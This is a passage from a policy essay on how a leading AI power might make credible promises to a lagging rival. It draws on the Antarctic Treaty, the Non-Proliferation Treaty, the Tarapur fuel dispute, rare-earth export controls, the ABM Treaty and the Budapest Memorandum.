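### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Forethought's model assumes that both sides make the same estimate of who will win. Real governments may each think they are ahead, and the more optimistic each is, the more it demands. On the logarithmic scale, though, only very strong optimism prevents a deal. If each side puts its own chance at 90 percent, each demands 3,981 units, and the two demands add up to less than 10,000. They exceed 10,000 only when each side puts its own chance above about 92 percent.

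This tolerance comes entirely from the fear of losing. A government that valued every unit equally would demand its expected winnings. Two such governments that each saw a 60 percent chance of victory would demand about 6,000 units each, and no deal could satisfy both. A negotiator therefore needs to know how much each government fears losing, as well as how likely it thinks it is to win.

Disagreement is a bigger problem for the argument against waiting, which holds only if neither side expects the odds to shift in its favor. A state with an impressive unannounced model has good reason to delay. Its rival may also see eagerness to sign as weakness.

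### Terms that nobody understands yet

An early deal divides resources that do not yet exist, among governments that cannot know what their successors will want. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave all citizens equal vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with the wealth. A government that relies on AI advice it does not understand could make a similar mistake on a larger scale.

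One safeguard is to cap the stakes. Forethought suggests that individuals might be allowed to stake no more than, say, a tenth of their eventual claim on future resources. Suppose each of the two states pledges a tenth of whatever it ends up with to a common pool, which they divide equally. The winner then has about 9,500 units and the loser about 500. At even odds, this deal is worth 3.34 points to each side, compared with 2 for no deal and 3.70 for an even split of everything. The capped deal provides nearly four fifths of the benefit of an even split and leaves nine tenths of the resources for later decisions. It is also easier to keep, because honoring it lowers the winner's score by only 0.02 points, compared with 0.30 for an even split.

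The parties could also agree on grounds for voiding the deal. Courts already release people from contracts because of duress or mistake. Forethought suggests also cancelling a deal if one party seriously misjudged the terms, given what it could have known when it signed. An AI model that both sides accept might decide such cases. Regret alone would not be enough, since one side of any insurance contract ends up paying.

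Between states, such a clause is risky because a leader that wants to stop paying will look for a mistake it can use to get out of the deal. The clause therefore needs narrow grounds for invoking it, a judge the leader does not control, and a rule for what the lagging party gets back.

### Expiry dates and the Antarctic Treaty

A shorter deal also limits the harm from bad terms. Forethought describes staged renegotiation, in which a first agreement covers only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and the parties commit to negotiating the rest near the end of that period.

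If the deal has to be renewed, whoever is stronger at renewal will dictate the new terms. If the odds are even at signing and 95 to 5 at renewal, the lagging party's share falls from half to 37 percent at best. Both sides can foresee this, so each may race to be the stronger one at renewal, and the deal may collapse long before it expires.

Forethought's example of a better arrangement is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Forethought argues that a provision for review after 30 years helped make the treaty possible, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But the treaty has no expiry date. Under Article XII, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), any state with a vote on Antarctic affairs could call a review conference once 30 years had passed from June 1961. A majority there could propose changes, but every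 voting state had to ratify them. If a change was not ratified within two years, any party could give notice and leave two years later.

This design weakens the incentive to race. The old terms continue until all the voting states agree on new ones, so a stronger party gains nothing by stalling until a deadline passes. Under Article IV, nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen its territorial claim or weaken another's, so building more bases before the review would not have improved a state's legal position. The United States made this freeze on claims a condition of signing, according to the US Department of State's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*.

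The approaching review put some pressure on the parties. *Polar Prospects*, a 1989 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, judged the date less significant than some had suggested, but said that having mining rules in place before 1991 would show that the treaty states could deal with new problems. The states had spent most of the 1980s negotiating such rules. According to *Averting the Battle for Antarctica*, they reasoned that agreement would be far easier before anyone discovered significant minerals. Forethought makes much the same argument.

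The Antarctic Treaty countries finished the mining agreement in 1988, but it never took effect. Australia and France refused to bring it into force and pressed for a ban on mining instead, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. The ban has no expiry date, though it becomes easier to review from 2048. According to Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*, the American negotiators refused to sign in 1991 without a withdrawal clause, and their chief delegate said that future generations deserved the right to decide. Early bargaining produced an agreement, but within a few years the parties no longer wanted its terms.

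Antarctica was an easier case than AI because nobody had found minerals there worth mining, and no state could have dominated the others by leaving the treaty. A drafter could still copy the treaty's structure: terms that continue by default, a rule that gains made between reviews do not improve a party's claim, and a long notice period before withdrawal. The notice period helps only if the lagging party could rebuild its AI program in that time. Leaving over a stalled amendment takes at least four years under the Antarctic rules, and an AI race could be over by then.

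### What a good date cannot secure

Good timing makes a deal attractive but not enforceable. Suppose two states agree to an even split when their odds are even, and one later finds that its chance of taking everything has risen to 99 percent. Keeping the deal is now worth 3.70 points to that state, and breaking it is worth 3.96. Each state signed because it might lose, but the winner no longer has that reason when it has to share. Forethought is "fairly unsure" that such a deal could work, though "more hopeful than not." Its hopes depend on separate enforcement measures, such as growing at a matched pace so that each side can still punish the other.

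An early deal can require more trust, because a side that drops out while the race is close gives up more. The two sides could avoid this if both keep developing AI and agree that the winner will compensate the loser. A broken promise would then leave the loser no worse off than if it had never signed, but the pact would do little to slow the race. A state that wants its rival to stop early has to either back its promise more strongly than it would need to later or arrange for the rival to give up only a little at a time.

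## Choosing what to promise: money, access or security

A leader can make its promise easier to believe by choosing what to promise. If it hands over the design of a vaccine, the lagging party can keep making the vaccine even if the two later fall out. A promise of twenty years of access to its best AI model is harder to believe, because the leader could withdraw access at any point.

Anything the leader has already delivered and cannot take back also reduces what it could gain by breaking its promise. In an earlier illustration, a leader broke its promise because it stood to gain 50 and lose 45. If it had delivered a fifth of the goods at the start, it could have gained only 40 by withholding the rest, so it would have kept its promise.

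*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization GovAI, identifies three things a leader could share: the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. A rival might also ask for defensive systems, security assurances or a say in decisions.

| What the leader promises | Can the leader take it back? | Does it need the leader's continued help? | Would it alarm the leader? |
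|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Only payments not yet made, or deposits in the leader's banks | No | Only in very large sums |
| Finished technologies, such as a vaccine design | No | Very little | Rarely |
| Remote access to a model | Yes, in minutes | Entirely | Not much, if the leader monitors its use |
| A copy of a model | No | Only for updates | Yes, if the model is among the best |
| Chips on the recipient's soil | Not easily | For repairs and replacements | Yes, in large numbers |
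| Defensive systems | Only if the leader operates them | Usually, because threats change | Sometimes, since a missile shield could also protect an attacker |
| Security assurances | Yes, at any time | Entirely | Rarely |
| Seats in decisions | Yes, if the leader controls the project | Entirely | Yes, if a seat carries a veto |

Clare, Manning and Dennis point out in their summary of the GovAI report that money gives recipients the most flexibility, although arranging the transfers would be difficult. Payment can be in cash, company shares or pledges of future profits. A lagging party that keeps its payments in the leader's banks, which the leader could freeze, is still relying on the leader's promise. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

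A threatened government may value a security assurance more than any sum of money, but if the leader breaks that assurance, the government is left with nothing. Shared defenses can be more durable when both sides benefit from them. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in orbit. Debris from a collision would endanger American satellites too, so the United States has its own reasons to keep sharing the data.

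### Remote access, copies and chips

A hospital could lose an AI model after a quarrel between its country and the leader if the model runs on the leader's computers rather than the hospital's own. Until such a quarrel, the hospital may not care where the model runs.

With remote access, the model stays on the leader's computers, and the recipient sends it requests over the internet. The leader can end the service in minutes. It can also slow the service down, filter the answers or substitute an older model, and the recipient may struggle to prove that the quality has fallen.

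In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its Claude models that it sold to Windsurf, which makes a programming tool. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was about to buy Windsurf, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access in July after a different company bought it. Until then Windsurf could offer its customers models from Google and others, an option that a country dependent on a single dominant supplier would not have.

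The leading American companies do not offer even this revocable access to the United States' main rivals. Dennis and colleagues found that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Belarus were all excluded from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as of January 2025.

A copy of a model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine what the model can do. Once the recipient has the weights and enough chips to run them, the leader cannot take the weights back or see how the recipient uses them. But the copy does not improve as the leader's own models do. If those models became twice as useful every year, after three years the copy would be an eighth as useful as the newest one.

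Chips on the recipient's soil also keep working after a quarrel, although the recipient will eventually need new ones. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip to China. This stopped new sales, but H20s already in Chinese data centers kept running. By July the government had promised to grant licenses. However, a leader could build in a way to disable its chips from a distance, which would make them almost as easy to withdraw as remote access.

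### What is safe to give is easy to withdraw

Benefit-sharing gives others some of the gains from AI while leaving the balance of power mostly unchanged. Medicines, aid and monitored access to a model usually count as benefit-sharing. Power-sharing changes the balance, for instance by giving a rival the weights of a leading model, offensive weapons or a veto over the leader's next project. The two can overlap, because a state that receives enough money can spend it on weapons.

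Leaders prefer benefit-sharing, but the control that makes it safe for them also makes it less convincing to a rival. Remote access is safe because the leader can end it if the recipient misuses the model, but the leader can end it just as easily once it no longer needs the recipient's cooperation. If the leader instead handed over a copy of its best model, the recipient could keep using it even if the leader broke its promise, but the copy would also help the recipient compete.

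This preference is strong in American policy debates. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a camp in Washington that thinks the risks of letting powerful AI spread beyond a few close allies outweigh the benefits of exporting it. The Center for a New American Security (2025) recommended working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on data centers, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in computing power. It also recommended offering other countries useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own advanced computing capacity.

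That advice makes sense for the supplier, but it leaves the recipient more dependent. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around promised benefits and then loses them may be more vulnerable than it was before the promise. They also warn that shared technology could narrow the gap enough to draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Giving the lagging party something it can keep doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may take the gift and race anyway. In the earlier example, a secure 10 units greatly lowered the trust that party needed, but only because it had to stop racing to get them. If it can take the 10 units and still race, with its 30 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.9 points, instead of 1.2. It will then stop only if it puts q at 36 percent or more, about the same as with no gift. The leader must therefore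 hand over such goods only as the lagging party gives up things it cannot quickly rebuild.

The dilemma is weaker for finished technologies. A cure for a disease or a better variety of wheat is hard to take back and adds little to a rival's military strength, so it is a good thing to share first. But sharing it is unlikely to persuade a great power to give up advanced AI.

### The offers on paper

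Several American writers have proposed offers to rivals, but they have said more about what the rivals should give up than about how those rivals could make the leader keep its promises. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one such offer, which he calls an "entente strategy." A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, build quickly and deny its adversaries chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. Its worst adversaries would eventually be isolated and better off accepting the same bargain, which is to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits."

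Amodei does not say which benefits an adversary would receive or what it could do if the benefits stopped. He also hopes that democracies could use AI to provide information that autocracies can't block, and that AI could help dissidents undermine repressive governments. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* points out that the benefits would therefore persuade autocracies to stop competing, and the same technology would then defeat their censorship. A government that cares most about staying in power would have good reason to refuse the offer. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and says it is also contrary to US national security interests.

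In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States make an offer to China and other adversaries. It would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. The United States would make the offer only once it was clear that it would "decisively win," when its rivals would have no better choice.

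That is the worst time for the lagging party to rely on a promise. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give the leader an advantage that could overcome even nuclear deterrence. He also considers an early arms control treaty unstable, because either side would be tempted to break out of it. But he does not explain why a victorious United States would keep its own guarantee. The benefits might also arrive late. In *The Project*, another part of the series, he expects national security to dominate at first and companies to pursue civilian uses once the world has stabilized.

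*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives a fuller list of benefits. States that joined the proposed agreement would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems and keep dangerous capabilities from nonmembers. Recipients could choose from subsidized access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, support for building their own expertise, and cash. States that stood to gain most from AI would have to contribute.

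O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights, so the benefits have to strengthen recipients without rewarding those that defect. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced hardware and software. A recipient has no comparable way to punish the United States for withholding benefits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which only states with certified regulation could import advanced chips. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, but he says the agreement would be much weaker if China stayed out and built its own supply of advanced chips.

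In GovAI's survey, which does not recommend any one bargain, Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might offer rivals restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They expect sharing with rivals to face greater political and security obstacles than sharing with other countries.

Other proposals come closer to power-sharing. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues for sharing the benefits of the most capable systems and some of the power over them. Daniel Kokotajlo's "Plan A," summarized in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), would have the United States and China slow development under a verified deal and spread AI broadly, partly to keep power from concentrating in a few hands. Such plans would give rivals something more durable,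 but the leader would have to give up much of its lead. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), researchers still need to work out what the others could do if a party with sole control of AI development broke its agreements.

### The nuclear bargain

O'Keefe and Amodei both cite "Atoms for Peace," President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, set out a similar bargain in law. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept international inspections. In return they received two main promises, both less definite than their own.

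Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. It sets no amounts, prices or delivery dates. Suppliers can therefore refuse a particular sale and still claim to be keeping the treaty.

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits all members, including the five recognized nuclear powers, to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. All five powers still have nuclear weapons, though the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because Washington and Moscow reduced their arsenals. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested many of its bombs, sued Britain at the International Court of Justice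 for failing to pursue disarmament. Two years later the court dismissed the case by its president's casting vote, without ruling on whether Britain had kept its promise, because it found that the two states had not been in a legal dispute when the suit began.

The bargain has nonetheless lasted for more than half a century. Members may leave on three months' notice, and some could then build a bomb, so the nuclear powers have a reason to keep them satisfied. Many members also value the assurance that their neighbors will not acquire nuclear weapons, which does not depend on the nuclear powers' generosity. If the lagging party to an AI agreement could no longer catch up, its freedom to leave would not give the leader a similar reason to keep it satisfied.

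### Fuel for Tarapur

The United States went back on a promise to India despite a more precise contract. In August 1963 the two countries signed a 30-year agreement under which the United States would supply enriched uranium for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. India owned the reactors but could not make the fuel for them, and it agreed to run them only on American enriched uranium.

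In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a different reactor that Canada had supplied. Four years later Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. After a grace period, the act barred nuclear exports to states like India unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. The 1963 agreement had required inspections only at Tarapur, and India refused the new condition.

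President Carter still wanted to send India fuel. In 1980 he overruled the regulators who had refused the export licenses, and the Senate let the sale stand by two votes. But the sale did not settle future supplies, and in 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would provide the fuel instead. India kept its reactors running because France could also make the fuel that the United States would no longer sell.

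Many Americans thought the 1974 test had betrayed the purpose of nuclear cooperation, while India held that Washington had changed the terms of a signed agreement. A guarantee for AI would invite similar accusations of bad faith if it let the leader add conditions later. The terms of access to AI can change even faster than they did for uranium. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted every country into three groups for access to advanced chips and model weights. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that by May the Trump administration was preparing to repeal the rule before it took effect, and the administration repealed it that month.

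India sought better protection when it negotiated a new nuclear deal with the United States. In March 2006 the United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve that could cover interruptions over the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies failed anyway, it would join India in asking other suppliers, including Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. That December, Congress passed a law stating that the reserve should not exceed the reactors' reasonable operating needs.

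A lagging party could ask for similar terms: spare chips, copies of older models that it could run without help, and the right to buy from others. The chips and models would have to last until it could find a new supplier or rebuild its own program. The right to buy from others would be worth little if the leader had become the only supplier of what the lagging party needed.

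## Leaving the lagging side able to retaliate

When the United States stopped supplying fuel for Tarapur, India could get it from France. A lagging party with no other supplier needs some way to hurt a leader that stops paying, and must keep that ability for as long as payments are due. Nuclear weapons could prevent the leader from conquering it. Control over materials the leader needs, or the ability to disrupt the leader's AI projects, might also discourage lesser breaches. AI could weaken all of these deterrents.

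### What it would take to disarm a nuclear state

A nuclear state deters attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to do unacceptable damage in reply, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Russia and China spread their missiles among submarines, trucks and hardened silos. To disarm either country, a leader would have to destroy the silos, find every submarine and truck, disable the command network, and shoot down whatever its rival still managed to launch, all at almost the same time.

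Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in Foreign Affairs in August 2025 that AI is unlikely to make this possible. In a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, they went through the obstacles:

- **Submarines.** Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but covering the oceans would take enormous numbers of sensors, some of them in waters the rival controls. The rival could also jam them or play recorded submarine noise. A single missed submarine might carry 200 warheads.
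- **Mobile launchers.** AI is well suited to searching satellite images for trucks. But a state can hide its launchers under netting, bridges and tunnels or build decoys, and neither requires advanced technology.
- **Command networks.** Some bunkers lie 700 meters underground. A cyberattack is the most plausible way in, but the attacker could not test it on the real network without seeming to start a war. British submarines also carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government.
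- **Missile defense.** Long-range missiles arrive within about 30 minutes at 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys cost much less than interceptors. Even a perfect shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by underwater drone or that smugglers had already hidden in a city.

A leader with a small chance of missing each weapon can have a large chance of missing at least one. In an invented example where each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the lagging party has 6 submarines and 60 mobile launchers, and the leader has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 66 is only 52 percent. If 20 warheads survive and the leader's defenses have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all is 12 percent.

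The leader would not know these probabilities either. James Fearon argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, 2025). A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, so he doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. He concludes that a state with well-protected nuclear forces would remain dangerous to invade even if its attacker had far better AI.

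### The case that AI could break deterrence

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has been impractical mainly because of its cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a state can add missiles more cheaply than its rival can add interceptors. Pimpale thinks AI could take over most of the engineering and administrative work that makes weapons expensive, cutting the leader's costs tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford satellites that detect submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Greater accuracy would also allow smaller warheads, which he thinks could reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands and make political leaders less reluctant to strike.

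The argument depends on how far the price of interceptors falls. Pimpale illustrates the reversal with an interceptor that costs $100,000, a hundredfold cut. The tenfold cut he forecasts would bring the price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and cheap decoys would still favor the side with the missiles. However, a leader with a much larger economy could win at equal prices by outspending its rival.

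Speed matters as much as cost. Winter-Levy compares how quickly the leader can turn AI progress into a military advantage with how quickly its rival can adapt. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites and interceptors and have time to respond, but they might not notice if the leader got much better at analyzing intelligence it already collects. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. That research would then overtake America's planned Columbia-class submarines before the last of them made its first patrol.

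AI could also help states hide. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, expects it to make military deception more effective and to act as what Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* calls a "fog of war machine."

A state with a large and varied arsenal can probably keep its deterrent if it has several years to adapt, while a state with few weapons, or one surprised by a sudden advance, can be less confident of this. A leader might also be willing to strike without being able to destroy all of its rival's weapons. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty, so a leader that could destroy most of those weapons might take more risks. The rival might respond by keeping its forces on higher alert or letting junior commanders order a launch, both of which make an accidental war more likely.

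### Would a state risk nuclear war over a payment?

Even a secure arsenal may not help the lagging party collect what it is owed. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more about the outcome has an advantage. A state facing conquest can accept a very high risk, which is why North Korea can deter the United States despite its tiny economy. But North Korea's weapons have not persuaded the United States to lift its sanctions.

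The lagging party seems well placed in such an auction if outcomes are valued on the logarithmic scale from earlier chapters. Suppose that the leader has 10,000 units and owes 3,000 of them to the lagging party, which would otherwise have 1 unit. A nuclear war would leave each side with a hundredth of a unit. The leader should accept no more than a 2.6 percent risk of war to keep the 3,000 units, because they add so little value for it on this scale. The lagging party should accept a risk of up to 63 percent to get them.

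The leader can avoid this contest by cheating a little at a time. If it cuts the payment by 5 percent, the lagging party loses only 0.02 points and should accept no more than a 0.4 percent risk of war to reverse the cut. A threat of nuclear war over such a small sum would be hard to believe, but fourteen successive cuts of that size would reduce the payment by more than half. Even the 63 percent figure is doubtful, because the scale measures only wealth, and a government that also counted the deaths would accept much less risk.

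Automating such a threat could make it more believable. An article in War on the Rocks considers whether Russia might invade Estonia or Poland and threaten nuclear strikes if NATO intervened. That threat would ordinarily lack credibility, but it might be more believable if a computer would carry it out. A lagging party could similarly program a computer to launch a nuclear strike if the leader missed a payment, but an accounting error or a software fault might then start a nuclear war.

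Nuclear weapons therefore protect the lagging side's survival better than its income. They can still help protect its income indirectly, because a state that does not fear invasion is freer to impose milder penalties, such as withholding exports.

### Supplies the leader cannot replace

Trade restrictions can be proportionate to the breach. A government that controls an essential material can delay a few export licenses after a late payment and stop all shipments after a default. This leverage lasts only until the leader finds another source, so a drafter needs to know how long that would take. The estimates below are rough and based on earlier projects.

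| Supply | Who controls it | How long replacement might take |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | ASML of the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier | A decade or more. ASML delivered prototypes in 2006, and mass production of chips with its machines began around 2019 |
| Advanced AI chips | Nvidia and other American firms design most of them, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan | Four to five years for one factory. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024 |
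| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States | Two to three years for an existing maker to add a factory, and longer for a newcomer |
| Rare earths and the magnets made from them | China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and makes over 90 percent of the strongest magnets | Several years for partial replacement, and perhaps a decade for the scarcer elements |

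The United States and its partners control most of this list, so China's main leverage over an American leader is rare earths. If China took the lead, the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers would have leverage over it, though China is trying to replace them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype lithography machine, and that the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028. The same suppliers could in principle pressure the United States, but they depend on it for protection.

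Suppose an embargo would cost the leader 20 units a year for the four years it needs to replace the supply, and breaking the promise would gain it 50 (again, invented numbers). If the leader values each year at nine tenths of the one before, the embargo costs it about 69 in today's terms, so it keeps its promise. But a stockpile that covers the first year lowers the cost to about 49, and the leader does better by breaking its promise. If AI helped the leader replace the supply in two years, the cost would be 38 even without a stockpile. The lagging party therefore has to keep watching the leader's stockpiles and new factories, and should ask for most of the payments before the leader could finish replacing the supply.

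### The rare-earth dispute

China showed how quickly this kind of pressure can work. On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers soon ran short, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week in May. In June, negotiators in London agreed that China would speed up its licenses and the United States would lift several export restrictions it had imposed in May, including one on chip-design software.

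The dispute escalated again that autumn. In late September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On October 9 China added five more rare earths to its controls and claimed the right to require licenses for some foreign-made goods that contained even traces of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. On October 30 he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend its latest export rules for a year. Washington also lowered some tariffs. China kept its licensing requirement from April.

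China thus obtained concessions within months from a country with a larger economy and better AI. But the concessions mostly reversed recent American measures, and either side can restore the rules it suspended for a year. China did not gain secure access to the best chips, and the United States tightened its limits on them again in November 2026.

China's use of this leverage also encouraged the United States to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, guarantee it a minimum price for ten years and support a new magnet plant, which the company expected to open in 2028. Japan had begun a similar effort after China disrupted its supplies in 2010, but it took more than a decade to cut its dependence from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

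### Growing in step

The lagging party could keep its leverage for longer if the leader never got too far ahead. Forethought proposes that two powers sign an agreement to grow in proportion, roughly keeping the balance they had at signing, and that each respond to the other's breaches while they are still small. For example, if the leader built more data centers than the agreement allowed, its rival could build more too or withhold some exports until the leader complied.

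This works only if each side can see the other's resources and military capabilities, and no single breach can decide the contest. Both sides must also value future cooperation more than a quick gain, as in the earlier formula for keeping a promise.

The faster capabilities grow, the sooner each side has to detect a breach. Suppose the leader has 60 units of strategic capability and its rival has 40, both have agreed to grow by 20 percent a year, and a lead of three to one would be decisive. If the leader secretly grows by 30 percent a year, it needs almost nine years to reach that lead. If AI lets it double its capability every year, it needs about 16 months. Annual inspections would leave plenty of time to respond in the slower case, but very little in the faster one. Forethought worries that a state could develop the decisive technologies in secret.

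The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is the closest precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against each other's missiles, first to two sites each and later to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at a site. The treaty also banned defenses based in space. Each side deliberately stayed vulnerable, so neither could strike first and expect to stop the other's retaliation.

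The treaty survived at least one serious breach. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States demanded its removal and refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the dispute continued. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. This breach fit Forethought's conditions well, because the building was easy to see, took years to build and would not have decided a war by itself. An illegal training run inside an ordinary data center would be much harder to spot.

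But the treaty allowed either side to leave on six months' notice. The United States withdrew in June 2002, when Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been. Russia responded by abandoning another arms treaty that had never taken effect. Fearon notes that the withdrawal seems to have encouraged Russia to develop weapons that can evade missile defenses, including a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon. Those weapons help protect Russia's deterrent, but they took many years to develop.

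A similar treaty for AI could limit interceptors in orbit, satellites that track submarines, and the computing power each side uses for military research. Pimpale suggests such limits but sees no reason for the leader to accept a treaty that benefits only its rival. A guarantee could give the leader a reason if, in return, the lagging party slowed its AI program or accepted safety rules. The lagging party could not stop its program altogether, however, because it needs one to grow in step.

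### Threatening the leader's AI projects

Sabotage is a more direct form of pressure. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, because it would fear for its own survival, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter everyone from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could be covert interference with a training run, but IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also describes physical strikes on data centers and their power supplies.

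This threat could support a guarantee because the lagging side could act while it could still constrain the leader. If the leader began a project that would give it a decisive advantage, the lagging side could try to stop the project. It might also threaten the data centers that would later generate the income the leader is supposed to share, though destroying them would reduce that income.

Critics doubt that either side could know when to act. A missile launch is obvious, but there is no agreed sign that an AI project has become dangerous. A government might wait too long for proof or attack a harmless project on suspicion. Pimpale warns that sabotage works only early, because a leader that is far enough ahead will already have trained the systems that matter. He adds that direct attacks on data centers or researchers would probably start a war.

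In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that covert attacks may be hard to trace, so the leader might be unable to deter them by threatening to retaliate, or might blame the wrong country. Fearon questions whether AI will free the leader from its vulnerability to nuclear attack. If it won't, rivals have much less reason to take such dangerous steps.

The leader can also make its projects harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less and be less tempting. This could make war less likely, but it would deprive the lagging side of a way to enforce the guarantee. A leader that hardened its data centers would need to back the guarantee in some other way, such as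 with chips held abroad as collateral.

### What Ukraine gave up

Ukraine gave up most of its potential leverage in return for assurances. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, the third-largest such arsenal in the world. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, not to use force against it except in self-defense, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. The Americans insisted on the word "assurances" rather than "guarantees" because they did not want to commit to defending Ukraine.

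Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking it. It required the signatories to take certain nuclear threats to the UN Security Council, but Russia has a veto there. The United States and Britain later sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons and aid, though the memorandum did not oblige them to.

Historians and former officials disagree about how much leverage Ukraine surrendered. Moscow controlled the launch codes, the long-range missiles were poorly suited to targets in nearby Russia, and the warheads needed maintenance that Ukraine could not easily provide. Some experts still think Ukraine, which had built many of the Soviet Union's missiles, could have gained control of the weapons within a few years. Doing so would have required a lot of money during an economic collapse, and Washington and Moscow would have opposed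 it. Ukraine therefore gave up the chance to build a deterrent, rather than a deterrent that already worked. A lagging party that stops developing advanced AI would make a similar sacrifice.

Ukraine received much of the material compensation it had negotiated. Under an agreement signed in January 1994, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power plants while Ukraine sent warheads to Russia for dismantling, so each side could stop if the other did. But the promise to respect Ukraine's borders had to hold after the last warhead left in June 1996, when Ukraine had nothing more to withhold.

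## Giving ownership now instead of a promise later

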